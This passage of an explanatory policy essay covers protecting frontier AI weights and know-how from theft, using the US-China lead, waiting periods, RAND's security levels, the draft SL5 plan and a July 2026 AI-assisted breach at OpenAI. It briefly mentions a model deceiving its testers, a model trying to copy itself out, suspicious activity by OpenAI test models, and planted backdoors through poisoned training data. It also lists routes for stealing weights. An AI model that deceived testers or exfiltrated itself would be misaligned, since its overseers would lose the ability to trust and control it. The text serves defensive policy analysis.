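If China steals the model before the first 90-day wait, the United States loses its whole lead, and any wait puts China ahead. If China steals it after that wait, the United States loses the remaining four months of its lead, but the American developer keeps what it learned from three months of testing. So for safety advocates, security matters most before the developer has used its lead for testing.

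A theft during a waiting period is especially damaging because the law would forbid the American developer to use its new model for research, while the thief could start at once. After 90 days, the thief might have improved the stolen model and taken the lead. A waiting period therefore makes good security more necessary, and a developer should have its strongest protection in place before the period begins, which in practice means before training ends.

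The example overstates how much a developer would lose by waiting, because the developer could continue its research and keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the rule into a mathematical model of how AI might speed up its own development. In their analysis, a 60-day wait applied to each new model delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, while a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

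Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reached broadly similar results. He assumed that a 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. In his median estimates, which he stresses are highly uncertain, this delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that built the model Gould and Bostock used, so his results are not independent confirmation of theirs.

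On these estimates, a 60-day rule would use up about four months of a seven-month lead if China kept its normal pace. That is less of the lead than the table suggests, but it also means the rule would provide less time. Gould and Bostock point out that four months is far short of the year or two Amodei wants. A seven-month lead is too short to provide that much time, which would require a much longer lead or a slowdown in China too.

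### How long a lead lasts

Winning and slowing down both require a lead that lasts long enough to be useful. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that worrying about AI safety would affect the race too little to matter, and that the effect might not even be negative. But China could still catch up for reasons unrelated to American safety work.

Published estimates suggest that the United States has kept its lead as both countries advance. The 2025 article estimated the lead at 7 to 10 months, and Anthropic's May 2026 paper put the United States "at least several months" ahead. These estimates are too rough to establish a trend, but they give no sign that China had caught up by May 2026 or that the United States had pulled far ahead.

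A roughly constant gap has two possible explanations, and the effect of an American slowdown depends on which is right. Chinese labs may be advancing just as fast through their own research, in which case each month the United States gives up would shorten its lead by a month. Or they may be keeping up by copying, in which case they would slow down too once there was less to copy. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes the second view, arguing that Chinese companies would progress more slowly if they had less capable American models to draw on. Anthropic's paper supports this in part, since it names large-scale distillation as one cause of the narrow gap, along with Chinese talent and weaknesses in the chip controls. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so its account needs checking against other evidence.

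The copying explanation also affects how a waiting period should be designed. The rule would restrict a developer's internal use of its new model but would not necessarily keep the model off the market. If the model were released, Chinese companies could distil it during the wait while its developer was barred from using it for research.

Supporters of both versions reply that the lead does not have to be permanent. In 2025 Amodei expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest, and thought it hardly mattered whether China's chip industry caught up over 10 to 15 years. Anthropic's paper estimates that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A hawk could use that lead to build up an advantage, while a safety advocate could use some of it to slow down, although Amodei's extra year or two might take up all of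 it.

Lifland thinks even this would not be enough, because making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a mutual slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Anthropic also supports safety talks with China, but it would widen the American lead first because it expects talks to go best when the United States is well ahead. Both plans depend on secure weights, because a theft would help China catch up during a pause and weaken the American position in negotiations.

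### Whether anyone would slow down

A lead makes it possible to slow down but does not oblige anyone to do so, and there is only modest evidence so far that developers will. Anthropic said in November that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen this period. Anthropic also delayed a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher.

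Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer of a 14-day wait per model generation almost absurdly small. He had earlier compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in thick fog, with Amodei proposing to slow down when the driver needs to stop. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the critical level, in which case the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

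Other critics doubt the motives and incentives of the company in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that a company that races to the front to set a good example also makes its competitors race. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The limited release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is some evidence for this, but it restricted customers' access to the model, while the waiting period concerns a model's use for research.

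Some of this disagreement comes from confusing the United States' lead over China with the leading American company's lead over its closest domestic rival. The United States may be seven months ahead of China while its top two companies are only weeks apart. If the leading company waits 90 days alone, its rival will overtake it long before China catches up, so even a company that sincerely wants to use the national lead to slow down cannot do so by itself. In 2025 Amodei pointed out that the same law can cover all Western companies but not rival states. If every American developer had to wait, none would fall behind a domestic rival by waiting. They would still lose some of their lead over China, but security against theft can reduce that loss.

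Whether a government would pass and keep such a law is less certain. A legislature that wants to stay "several steps ahead" can always find a reason to gain one more step before slowing down. Officials would probably be most tempted to do this when a new model brought large military advantages. Amodei's answer, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. That is a reason to take the precautions, but those in power may not agree. Safety advocates therefore take a real risk if they help protect a lead without securing any commitment about how it will be used.

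### Who would be more careful

The safety version also assumes that the world would be safer if the leading country slowed down. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese government to skip precautions in a race to superintelligence. If China were more careful than the United States, an American lead could increase the danger.

Anthropic's paper presents evidence that Chinese labs are less careful about misuse. In 2025 only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese labs published any safety test results, and none published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation applied a common jailbreaking technique to a 2025 DeepSeek model, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

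This evidence is relevant to the risk of chatbots helping criminals, but less relevant to the risk of losing control of a system that improves itself. American companies have had serious failures of control too. The incident that alarmed Amodei happened at OpenAI, and he acknowledged similar but less severe ones across the industry, including at Anthropic. A lab with better filters against misuse may still be taking the greater risk if it is further along in automating its own research.

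Chinese attitudes are also mixed. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned in November that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.3, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". On 20 November, the day after meeting President Xi Jinping, President Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's brief record of the meeting adds little detail.

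A developer with a comfortable lead can spend months on testing with less risk of being overtaken than one with a rival close behind. This holds in either country, so the argument doesn't have to assume that Americans are more careful by nature. But it does need some reason to expect the American leader to take that extra time, such as a law that requires waiting or evaluators who can tell the public when a company cuts corners. Without one, a safety advocate has much less reason to prefer an American lead.

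A hawk relies less on the assumption. Anthropic's paper argues that authoritarian governments have always depended on people to watch and punish other people, and that powerful AI could end that dependence. It also predicts that armed forces will put new AI capabilities into use within weeks. Someone who accepts those arguments would oppose a Chinese lead even if Chinese labs tested their models perfectly.

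### Telling the two goals apart

Until someone uses the lead, the two goals call for much the same policy, and a single law can satisfy supporters of both. The difference appears once a developer has a new model that could speed up its research. Hawks would then judge the policy by the number of months between the best American and Chinese models. Safety advocates would look at how long the developer waited during those months before using the model in research, which tests it ran in that time, and whether it fixed the problems it found.

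These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same policy. Suppose the lead grows from seven months to twelve while every American company puts its new models to work immediately. A hawk would call the policy a success, while a safety advocate would say the country had wasted the time it gained. Now suppose the lead shrinks from seven months to three because companies waited to deploy a model, discovered that it was deceiving its testers, and corrected it. The safety advocate would be satisfied, but the hawk would be alarmed. Security could have been equally excellent in both cases, because preventing theft protects the option to slow down but doesn't determine whether companies use it.

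A legislator who wants support from both groups could settle part of this dispute in advance. The law could set a minimum lead for the country to try to keep, and require developers to use part of any lead beyond that for testing. With a four-month minimum, for example, a seven-month lead would leave three months, enough for one full 90-day wait even under the table's pessimistic assumptions. Hawks and safety advocates would still disagree about what the minimum should be, but each could check whether the other was keeping to the bargain.

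## Ranking the attackers and choosing a level of protection

Both goals require choosing which thieves to stop. A criminal gang that steals a model and passes it around can defeat an effort to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Preserving a lead over China requires keeping out one of the world's most capable intelligence services. That is much harder, and a lab that attempts it spends money and researchers' time that could have gone into stopping the gang.

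The usual terms for ranking attackers and choosing a level of protection come from RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and frontier AI companies, listed the ways to steal weights, and sorted attackers into five classes. They then estimated which classes could carry out each kind of theft and defined five levels of protection to match.

### The routes to the weights

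RAND's researchers grouped the 38 routes into nine categories.

| Category | Routes | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploits software flaws, from old ones with a published fix to a stockpile of unknown ones |
| Taking over credentials | 4 | Tricks staff, guesses or finds passwords, then widens the access gained |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Attacks the system that decides who may enter |
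| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finds a configuration mistake, a less protected copy or a weaker way in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Attacks machine-learning software, or copies the model through its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Taps lines, picks up stray signals or reaches a disconnected network |
| Physical access | 7 | Enters the building or plants a device, up to armed break-in and military takeover |
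| Supply chain | 3 | Compromises equipment, software or vendors the lab relies on |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, blackmails or plants an employee, or gains leverage over the organisation |

The count includes distillation. RAND found real cases of most routes being used, usually against targets other than AI labs. For a few, it relied on experts who expected the method to work soon or who knew of secret uses.

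The experts then scored each route from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each class of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company. Each score is for a single operation, so an attacker who can make many attempts has a better chance of success. Eight routes scored 1 for every class up to criminal syndicates and insiders, but higher for states. Both criminals and states can use most of the remaining routes, so many of the defenses against states also keep out criminals.

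A thief needs only one working path to the weights, so a lab with excellent network security can still lose them to a bribed technician or through a forgotten copy on a test server. RAND warns that spending more on one category of defense does not make up for a gap in another.

### Attacker classes and security levels

RAND calls the attacker classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines each by the largest operation it covers.

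| Class | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget up to | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | 10 | Several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state | 100 | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the strongest states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

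The classes also differ in what the attackers start with. An OC3 attacker may already work at the company, while an OC5 operation can use access that a state has built up over decades. States are also stronger than their budgets suggest, because an intelligence service that has already paid for its tools can reuse them at little extra cost.

These are classes of operation, so one country can run operations in more than one class. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Whether a lab needs SL4 or SL5 to keep China out therefore depends on how badly the Chinese government wants the model. A model that could automate AI research would presumably be among its top targets.

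Each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it:

- SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as regular software updates and a second proof of identity at login.
- SL2 applies good practice everywhere, keeps weights on servers only, logs sensitive activity and brings in outside testers. It does not cover insiders, who are one of the biggest risks left at this level.
- SL3 cuts the number of people who can reach the weights and makes them work through software that is hard to copy from. Two independent layers of defence protect the weights in case one fails.
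- SL4 moves critical protections from software into hardware, including a limit on how fast data can leave. It requires four independent layers, and the company also vets its investors.
- SL5 puts the weights on a completely isolated network behind eight independent layers, with supervised access for everyone.

RAND describes SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" stop the matching attackers. For SL5, it says only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop most of them. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted that the weights could not be safe unless the number of people authorised to access them fell to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. A legislator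 who writes "SL5" into a law is therefore setting a goal without expert consensus that the measures would achieve it.

### What SL5 would take

In 2024 RAND judged that labs could not yet reach SL5 and expected them to need help from national security agencies. Standard industry methods and off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a capable and determined state. But a commercial model has to be connected because customers use it over the internet. RAND recommended developing hardware that would let a model answer questions while keeping its weights locked inside.

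The most detailed plan so far comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 whose members include security engineers from frontier labs, data-centre operators and government specialists. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of that plan. Its goal is for labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

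The draft also changes the kind of lab that SL5 is for. Its main case is a company close to fully automating AI research, which would earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it. Such a company could keep the model off the internet and still get most of its value, so the need to serve customers would be less of an obstacle to isolation. Labs that still want to sell access might instead use the design in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* for SL5 buildings that only run finished models, with limited connectivity and fixed software.

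Thiergart and colleagues propose two zones, one inside the other. The outer zone is a network with no outside connection, where researchers and AI models can write and run experimental code fairly freely. The inner zone consists of "weight enclaves", the only places where a machine may access the weights directly. Nobody may write code interactively in an enclave, and every program must pass tests and receive a digital signature before it runs there.

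A physical limit on the enclave's outgoing connection is meant to stop the weights leaving even if every other defence fails. If the limit were, for example, one megabit per second, a two-terabyte file would take about six months to send. The connection could still carry roughly 20,000 words of text a second, enough for 400 AI agents each writing 50 words a second. A lab that wanted to run 100,000 agents would need a much higher limit, which would also speed up a theft. This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some called them a very useful defence, while others said they would badly disrupt legitimate work.

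The physical rules resemble those for buildings that hold American intelligence secrets. Protected areas have shielding against stray radio signals and double doors that admit one person at a time. They have no wireless devices, and no windows if safety codes allow it. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

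The draft leaves three problems open. A private company may be unable to vet employees well enough without government help. Nobody knows whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand an attack by a state. If they cannot, labs might have to carry large transfers on encrypted drives, which could rule out training one model across several data centres. Current AI chips are also not secure enough. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor for some of their protection, and the security claims for commercial chips generally exclude physical attacks. Chipmakers need years to add the missing protections, so a lab that waits for a clear threat before requesting them will get them too late.

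### Where the labs are now

The rating the *Financial Times* reported in December would put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or slightly below. Anthropic admits that its safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders, which fits the lower end of that range because RAND's SL3 covers insiders.

That rating is second-hand and disputed. A single number can also mislead, because RAND's levels describe systems, and one company may protect its weights well but its source code badly. Both companies know what the top level involves, since the SL5 draft acknowledges contributions from OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though it notes that this does not imply endorsement.

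A lab at SL3 can probably resist a criminal gang but would probably lose to a state that made a serious effort. If the labs are slightly below SL3, they still have work to do against both kinds of attacker, so the order in which they do it matters.

### Terrorists first or states first

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and co-wrote the nonproliferation paper that Toner criticised, would first protect against terrorists, criminals and insiders. He thinks protection against superpowers is extremely hard and arguably much less important than SL3 or SL4.

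Hendrycks's main reason is deterrence. A state that misuses a stolen model has cities, an economy and data centres that other states can threaten, while a terrorist group has little to lose. He expects the great powers to restrain one another, partly by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, and thinks they share an interest in keeping powerful AI away from terrorists. He also expects that secrecy strict enough to stop a superpower would slow American labs, because many of their researchers come from rival countries or have family there and would not get a security clearance.

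Deterrence works less well against theft itself, because a government can steal weights quietly and deny it, and a victim that has not noticed the theft cannot retaliate. The threat of retaliation also does little to reduce race pressure, since a rival that has secretly caught up makes the race closer even if it never attacks anyone.

Aschenbrenner wanted security that could withstand state attackers because the theft of an automated researcher could permanently end the United States' lead. Harjas, whose main concern is alignment, reaches the same conclusion because a theft would leave no time for safety work. Thiergart and colleagues also design for the point when AI takes over AI research. Sella Nevo, lead researcher on RAND's report, called for a national sprint to SL5 in an essay for IFP, a Washington think tank.

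Safety advocates are themselves split over which attackers matter most. Hendrycks and Harjas both fear catastrophe, but Hendrycks's priorities suit someone who worries about an engineered pandemic or an attack on a power grid, which a small group could carry out with a stolen model. Harjas is thinking of two countries racing to build systems that neither can control, where the thief that matters is a state with enough chips and researchers to use what it steals. His view of which attackers matter is therefore closer to a China hawk's than to Hendrycks's.

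Nevo also expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources. RAND's scores describe what each class of attacker could do in 2024, so a gang with an AI model that is good at hacking may since have gained methods that once required a state's resources. Even under Hendrycks's ranking, it may therefore take SL4 to stop criminals whom SL3 would have stopped two years ago.

### A worked comparison

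The numbers in this example are invented. A lab has a 20% chance of losing a model to a non-state thief and a 60% chance of losing it to a state. It can afford only one of two security programmes. Option A concentrates on criminals and insiders, and option B concentrates on states.

We can compare the options by multiplying the cut in each risk by a weight for how much harm that kind of theft would do, and adding the results. With a weight of 10 for non-state theft and 2 for state theft, option A scores 10 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.6.

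| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of non-state theft | 20% → 5% | 20% → 15% |
| Chance of state theft | 60% → 55% | 60% → 40% |
| Score with weights of 10 (non-state) and 2 (state) | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Score with weights of 1 (non-state) and 10 (state) | 0.65 | 2.05 |

Someone whose main fear is terrorism would choose option A, and someone whose main fear is a Chinese lead would choose option B, even though they agree on every probability. Option A is better by 10 percentage points against non-state thieves, and option B is better by 15 points against states. If the non-state weight stays at 10, option B therefore ranks higher once the state weight passes about 6.7. A person who considers non-state theft somewhat worse can still have good reason to defend against states first.

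The result also depends on how well option B protects against states. If it reduced the chance of state theft only to 50%, and the non-state weight were 10, the state weight would have to exceed 20 for option B to come out ahead. Hendrycks's doubts about feasibility could therefore justify his ranking even for someone who worries a good deal about China. A security chief presenting this choice to a board should show the harm weights separately from the expected reductions in theft risk, because the board can debate the weights but needs technical evidence to judge the reductions.

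Real programmes overlap more than these two. RAND generally advises labs to finish one level before investing heavily in the next, but suggests that a lab that has to climb several levels in a few years start the slow parts of the higher ones early. A lab could therefore bring every dangerous model up to SL3 now while ordering the chips and buildings for SL5, then move a model to the SL5 facilities before that model can automate research. Hawks and both kinds of safety advocate could support that order of work, though they would still disagree about how much to spend on each part.

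### Threats that a list centred on China leaves out

A hawk's list of attackers may include only Chinese intelligence. Other states also steal, some for different reasons. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, and its hackers are known for stealing money. A government short of cash might sell a stolen model, as a criminal group might.

A state that steals model weights can also lose them to other attackers. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. Other attackers soon built one of the tools into WannaCry, malicious software that locked victims' files and demanded payment. According to RAND, WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Model weights are harder to leak than a hacking tool because the file is much larger, but a foreign laboratory using them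 would have to give many engineers access, which would make a leak more likely.

Leakage changes the invented example. Suppose the state weight of 2 covers only what the state itself would do with the model. If the file might later reach criminals, the weight has to rise by 10 times the chance of that leak. Above a chance of about 47%, the weight passes 6.7, and even someone who thinks only terrorists and criminals do serious harm should prefer option B. Hendrycks's ranking therefore depends partly on how well foreign governments would guard stolen American models. The example doesn't prove him wrong, because nobody knows the real chance of a leak.

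Sabotage differs from theft because the attacker wants to damage the model and may never copy it. RAND's report deals only with theft, but Thiergart and colleagues also protect the integrity of models, since someone who tampers with training data could plant a hidden fault that tests do not reveal. An angry employee might do this, as might a rival state trying to hold the United States back. Their draft requires labs to hold outside data in a separate area and screen it before use, but they admit that the best available screening does not stop sophisticated attackers. For safety advocates, a sabotaged model could be worse than a stolen one, because its developer would go on trusting it.

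A company's own leaders could also misuse a model, for instance by secretly removing its safeguards or using it against political opponents. Defences against theft offer little protection, because leaders already control the weights. The SL5 draft requires two people to approve sensitive operations, but a chief executive who can dismiss both of them may be able to get round the rule. The draft also lets the company's own chief security officer certify its protected sites. A policy designed to address this threat would give an outsider one of the approvals, or send a record of each use of the weights to someone the chief executive cannot dismiss. Hawks have less reason to ask for such a check, since a leader's misuse might not help China.

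Thiergart and colleagues also treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, and note that many defences against states would help contain it.

### How a wrong choice shows

If a lab pays for shielded rooms and intelligence-style vetting while outsiders still get in through ordinary account takeovers, that is a sign it chose the wrong level of protection. A break-in at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how this could happen.

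Three researchers from the security company Hacktron got into OpenAI's systems through its public discussion forum. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the forum's software used an image-processing tool with a known flaw and had not adopted the fix that the tool's developers made about a year earlier. A mistake in OpenAI's login system then let the researchers move from the forum to employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there to the company's internal code. This took less than 72 hours in total, according to *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (The Hacker News, 2026). The researchers told OpenAI about three hours after getting into the forum, and only then took over an employee's account to see how far the problem reached. They proved their access to the code with a harmless suggested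 edit and stopped. OpenAI fixed its part within about 14 hours of the warning and paid them $6,500.

Deutscher dates these events to June, which appears to be an error. Hacktron's own post, as quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026), gives 25 July. A Chinese-language account of the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting, 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, dates the start of the work to 23 July.

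People familiar with the code told the *Journal* that it included OpenAI's algorithmic secrets but no model weights. OpenAI said the researchers had read only limited material. The break-in therefore shows that valuable know-how was poorly protected. RAND has since drawn up a separate scale for protecting this kind of know-how.

On RAND's scale, three people working for a few days look much more like an OC2 operation than an OC3 one. However, they had help from AI models, which RAND's 2024 classes do not include. They first used a version of Claude Opus 4.8 reserved for vetted security professionals, which failed to produce a working attack. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day it had found a way in. The two weaknesses were an old flaw and a configuration mistake, both ordinary problems that RAND's lower levels are meant to catch. Isolated enclaves would have kept the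 weights out of reach from the forum, but they would not have fixed the login system that led to the code.

Earlier incidents were similarly ordinary. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI believed the intruder who got into its internal messaging system in 2023 was a lone individual with no ties to a foreign government. The people who accessed Claude Mythos without permission in April 2026 guessed its location using information stolen from a supplier. Labs can also fail to act on warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff noticed suspicious activity by the company's test models well before the breach but let the test continue.

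These cases support prioritising basic security, but they are a biased sample because successful spies keep their thefts secret. RAND's national security experts said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A legislature that learns only from reported break-ins will therefore keep strengthening defences against weaker attackers, even if states commit more of the thefts.

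AI also makes small weaknesses more dangerous by helping attackers combine them. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, describes asking ChatGPT to check his simple personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes, many of them probably harmless alone but possibly serious in combination. A lab can run the same kind of check on its own systems, at little cost, before an attacker does.

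The opposite mistake, neglecting states, is harder to detect. A lab could pass every SL3 audit while a foreign service copied each new model. Outsiders might notice a sudden jump in a Chinese developer's models that its chips and published research do not explain, but distillation or an unpublished discovery could look much the same. By the time American intelligence agencies confirmed a theft, the thief could have been using the model for months.

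Realistic tests can show, before a theft, whether a lab's weakness is in its basic security or its defences against states. One team could start with an ordinary employee's account and try to reach the weights. Another, with experience of intelligence operations, could also try to break into the building, work through suppliers and recruit staff. If the first team succeeds, the lab should fix its accounts and software before it pays for more shielding. If only the second succeeds, the lab is ready to spend on defences against states. The company should not be the only judge of the results, because it has a commercial reason to call a narrow failure a pass.

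## Deciding what to protect besides the weights

Even if a lab keeps its weights secure, others can still obtain much of what went into them by stealing its know-how or distilling its models. China hawks want to prevent both. Safety advocates have mixed interests, because some of a lab's knowledge concerns the dangers of its own models, and outsiders need that knowledge to check the lab's work.

### Know-how and why it leaks

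*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's weight-security framework to know-how. It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. Some insights concern the main training run, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Others are cheaper methods that developers apply afterwards, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Still others make a finished model cheaper to run or more capable in use. The definition excludes weights, raw data and general knowledge that is already public.

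Insights are valuable because they let developers get more out of the same chips. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. A stolen training method can also stay useful after a stolen model has gone out of date, because the thief can use it to improve every later model they train.

The researchers consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal insights. Most also apply to weights, but six are new, including coaxing secrets out of staff in conversation, learning them from former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. None of these would get a thief a two-terabyte file of weights, but some of the most valuable insights fit into a few sentences. Experts at RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

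A lab can also limit its weights to a few servers and a few people, but its researchers have to know the methods they work with, so copies of those methods spread through the company. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit some of the resulting weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Hacktron's July 2026 break-in at OpenAI, which reached code containing algorithmic secrets but no weights, fits that judgement.

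RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) use the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and builds on the matching level for weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateur | Intrusion detection, private AI tools for internal tests | Minimal |
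| ISL2 | Professional opportunist | Need-to-know sharing, encrypted devices, exit procedures, whistleblower protection | Small |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Formal compartments, document tracking, a ban on personal devices | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Standard operation by a leading state | Isolated networks, limits on foreign travel, reviews of what staff publish | Changes how the organisation operates |
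| ISL5 | Top-priority operation by one of the strongest states | No remote work, vetted staff, nobody working across the top compartments | Severe, and may need government help |

A compartment is a set of secrets open only to the people who need them, so that a spy who gets into one learns nothing about the others. Compartments matter more for insights than for weights because insights aren't kept in a single place that the lab can lock. They also make research harder, since good ideas often come from combining work in different areas. The experts mostly agreed about the lowest two levels of security. For the higher levels, they agreed that strong security was necessary against states and very costly, but disagreed about whether it was worth it.

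A lab can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. It might choose SL4 for the weights and ISL2 for the insights if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

### Aschenbrenner's case for protecting secrets first

Aschenbrenner argued for nearly the opposite order in *Situational Awareness*. He reasoned that labs were already working out the methods that would lead to AGI, so they needed to protect those methods years before weights needed the same protection.

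He estimated that better algorithms tripled the value of a given amount of computing each year, with further gains from improving how people use the models. He thought that if American labs kept their methods secret, their advantage could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing. He estimated that export controls raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold, so he considered secrecy much more important than the chip rules Washington was focusing on.

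At a threefold gain each year, a tenfold advantage takes about two years and a hundredfold advantage about four. A seven-month lead is equivalent to only about twice the computing power. Aschenbrenner predicted a large advantage only if the labs kept their secrets, and he expected them to fail without better security, so these figures do not refute him. But his estimate also depends on Chinese labs not finding the same methods themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks and others for years. Secrecy is worth much less for the short-lived ones.

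Aschenbrenner thought the secrets could be defended. He argued that only a few dozen people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough, and that a lab can vet and monitor that many. He pointed to trading firms that keep their secrets even though an employee could give away the firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation.

For a hawk, this is a case for broad secrecy, since nearly any method that makes training cheaper would help a Chinese lab. Someone trying to stop terrorists has less reason to worry about most insights, because a terrorist group can't train a frontier model even with perfect instructions. The exceptions are cheap methods of improving a finished model, which a small team could apply to an open-weight model. A nonproliferation policy would protect a short list of these methods and could leave the protection of most other insights to the companies.

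### What secrecy costs safety

Outsiders can judge a lab's precautions only if the lab discloses something about them. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) named five kinds of information worth sharing: the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, the goals developers train models to pursue, their reasons for thinking their precautions are sufficient, their progress in automating AI research, and reports from whistleblowers. She warned that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse for withholding information about risks.

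Broad secrecy could easily hide all five. Under ISL4, the company reviews what its staff publish, and reviewers may struggle to tell a trade secret from an embarrassing test result. Compartmentalizing information can also keep the company's safety staff from seeing enough of a model's development to notice a problem.

Toner replies that the information the public needs hardly overlaps with the secrets a rival wants, which are mainly model designs, training methods and datasets. If so, a law could protect research on capabilities and still require disclosure about safety. How well this works depends on the kind of safety research.

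Test results are easy to report without revealing how a model was trained. A developer can say that its model helped novices plan a biological attack, though it should send the dangerous details only to the government. Incident reports are nearly as easy, because the developer can immediately describe what went wrong and withhold the method of attack until it has fixed the flaw. Progress in automating research is harder to report safely. A lab that publishes how much faster AI makes its work doesn't reveal its methods, but rivals learn that the approach is worth copying.

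Alignment research can't be cleanly separated from capability research when a method makes models both safer and more useful, as RLHF does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that anyone who had stolen RLHF before publication could have greatly improved both the usability and the alignment of every later model they trained. A model that does what people intend is safer in many ways and is also a better product. A rule that released alignment research and protected capability research would have required both releasing and protecting RLHF.

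The two goals conflict most directly over such methods. A safety advocate who fears losing control of AI wants Chinese labs to have the best alignment techniques, since a Chinese system that escaped control would endanger Americans too. To a hawk, sharing those techniques would give a competitor a better product. Sharing them only among American labs would satisfy the hawk but leave Chinese systems as dangerous as before.

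For most other findings, a legislature can reduce the conflict by choosing who receives them. Toner distinguishes disclosure to the public, to the government and to an independent auditor, who could work inside the company under a confidentiality agreement. She points out that the company already stores the sensitive information on its systems, where spies may reach it. Giving a copy to a well-protected government office may therefore add little risk, while posting it on a website would clearly add more.

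### How distillation works

The other route to a lab's capabilities runs through the answers it sells. In distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the model that learns from it is the student. A developer usually takes four steps:

1. It collects questions in the area it wants to improve, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, often asking for the reasoning as well.
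3. It throws out the bad answers, for instance by running the code or having another model score them.
4. It trains the student on what is left, shifting the student's weights to make the teacher's answers more likely.

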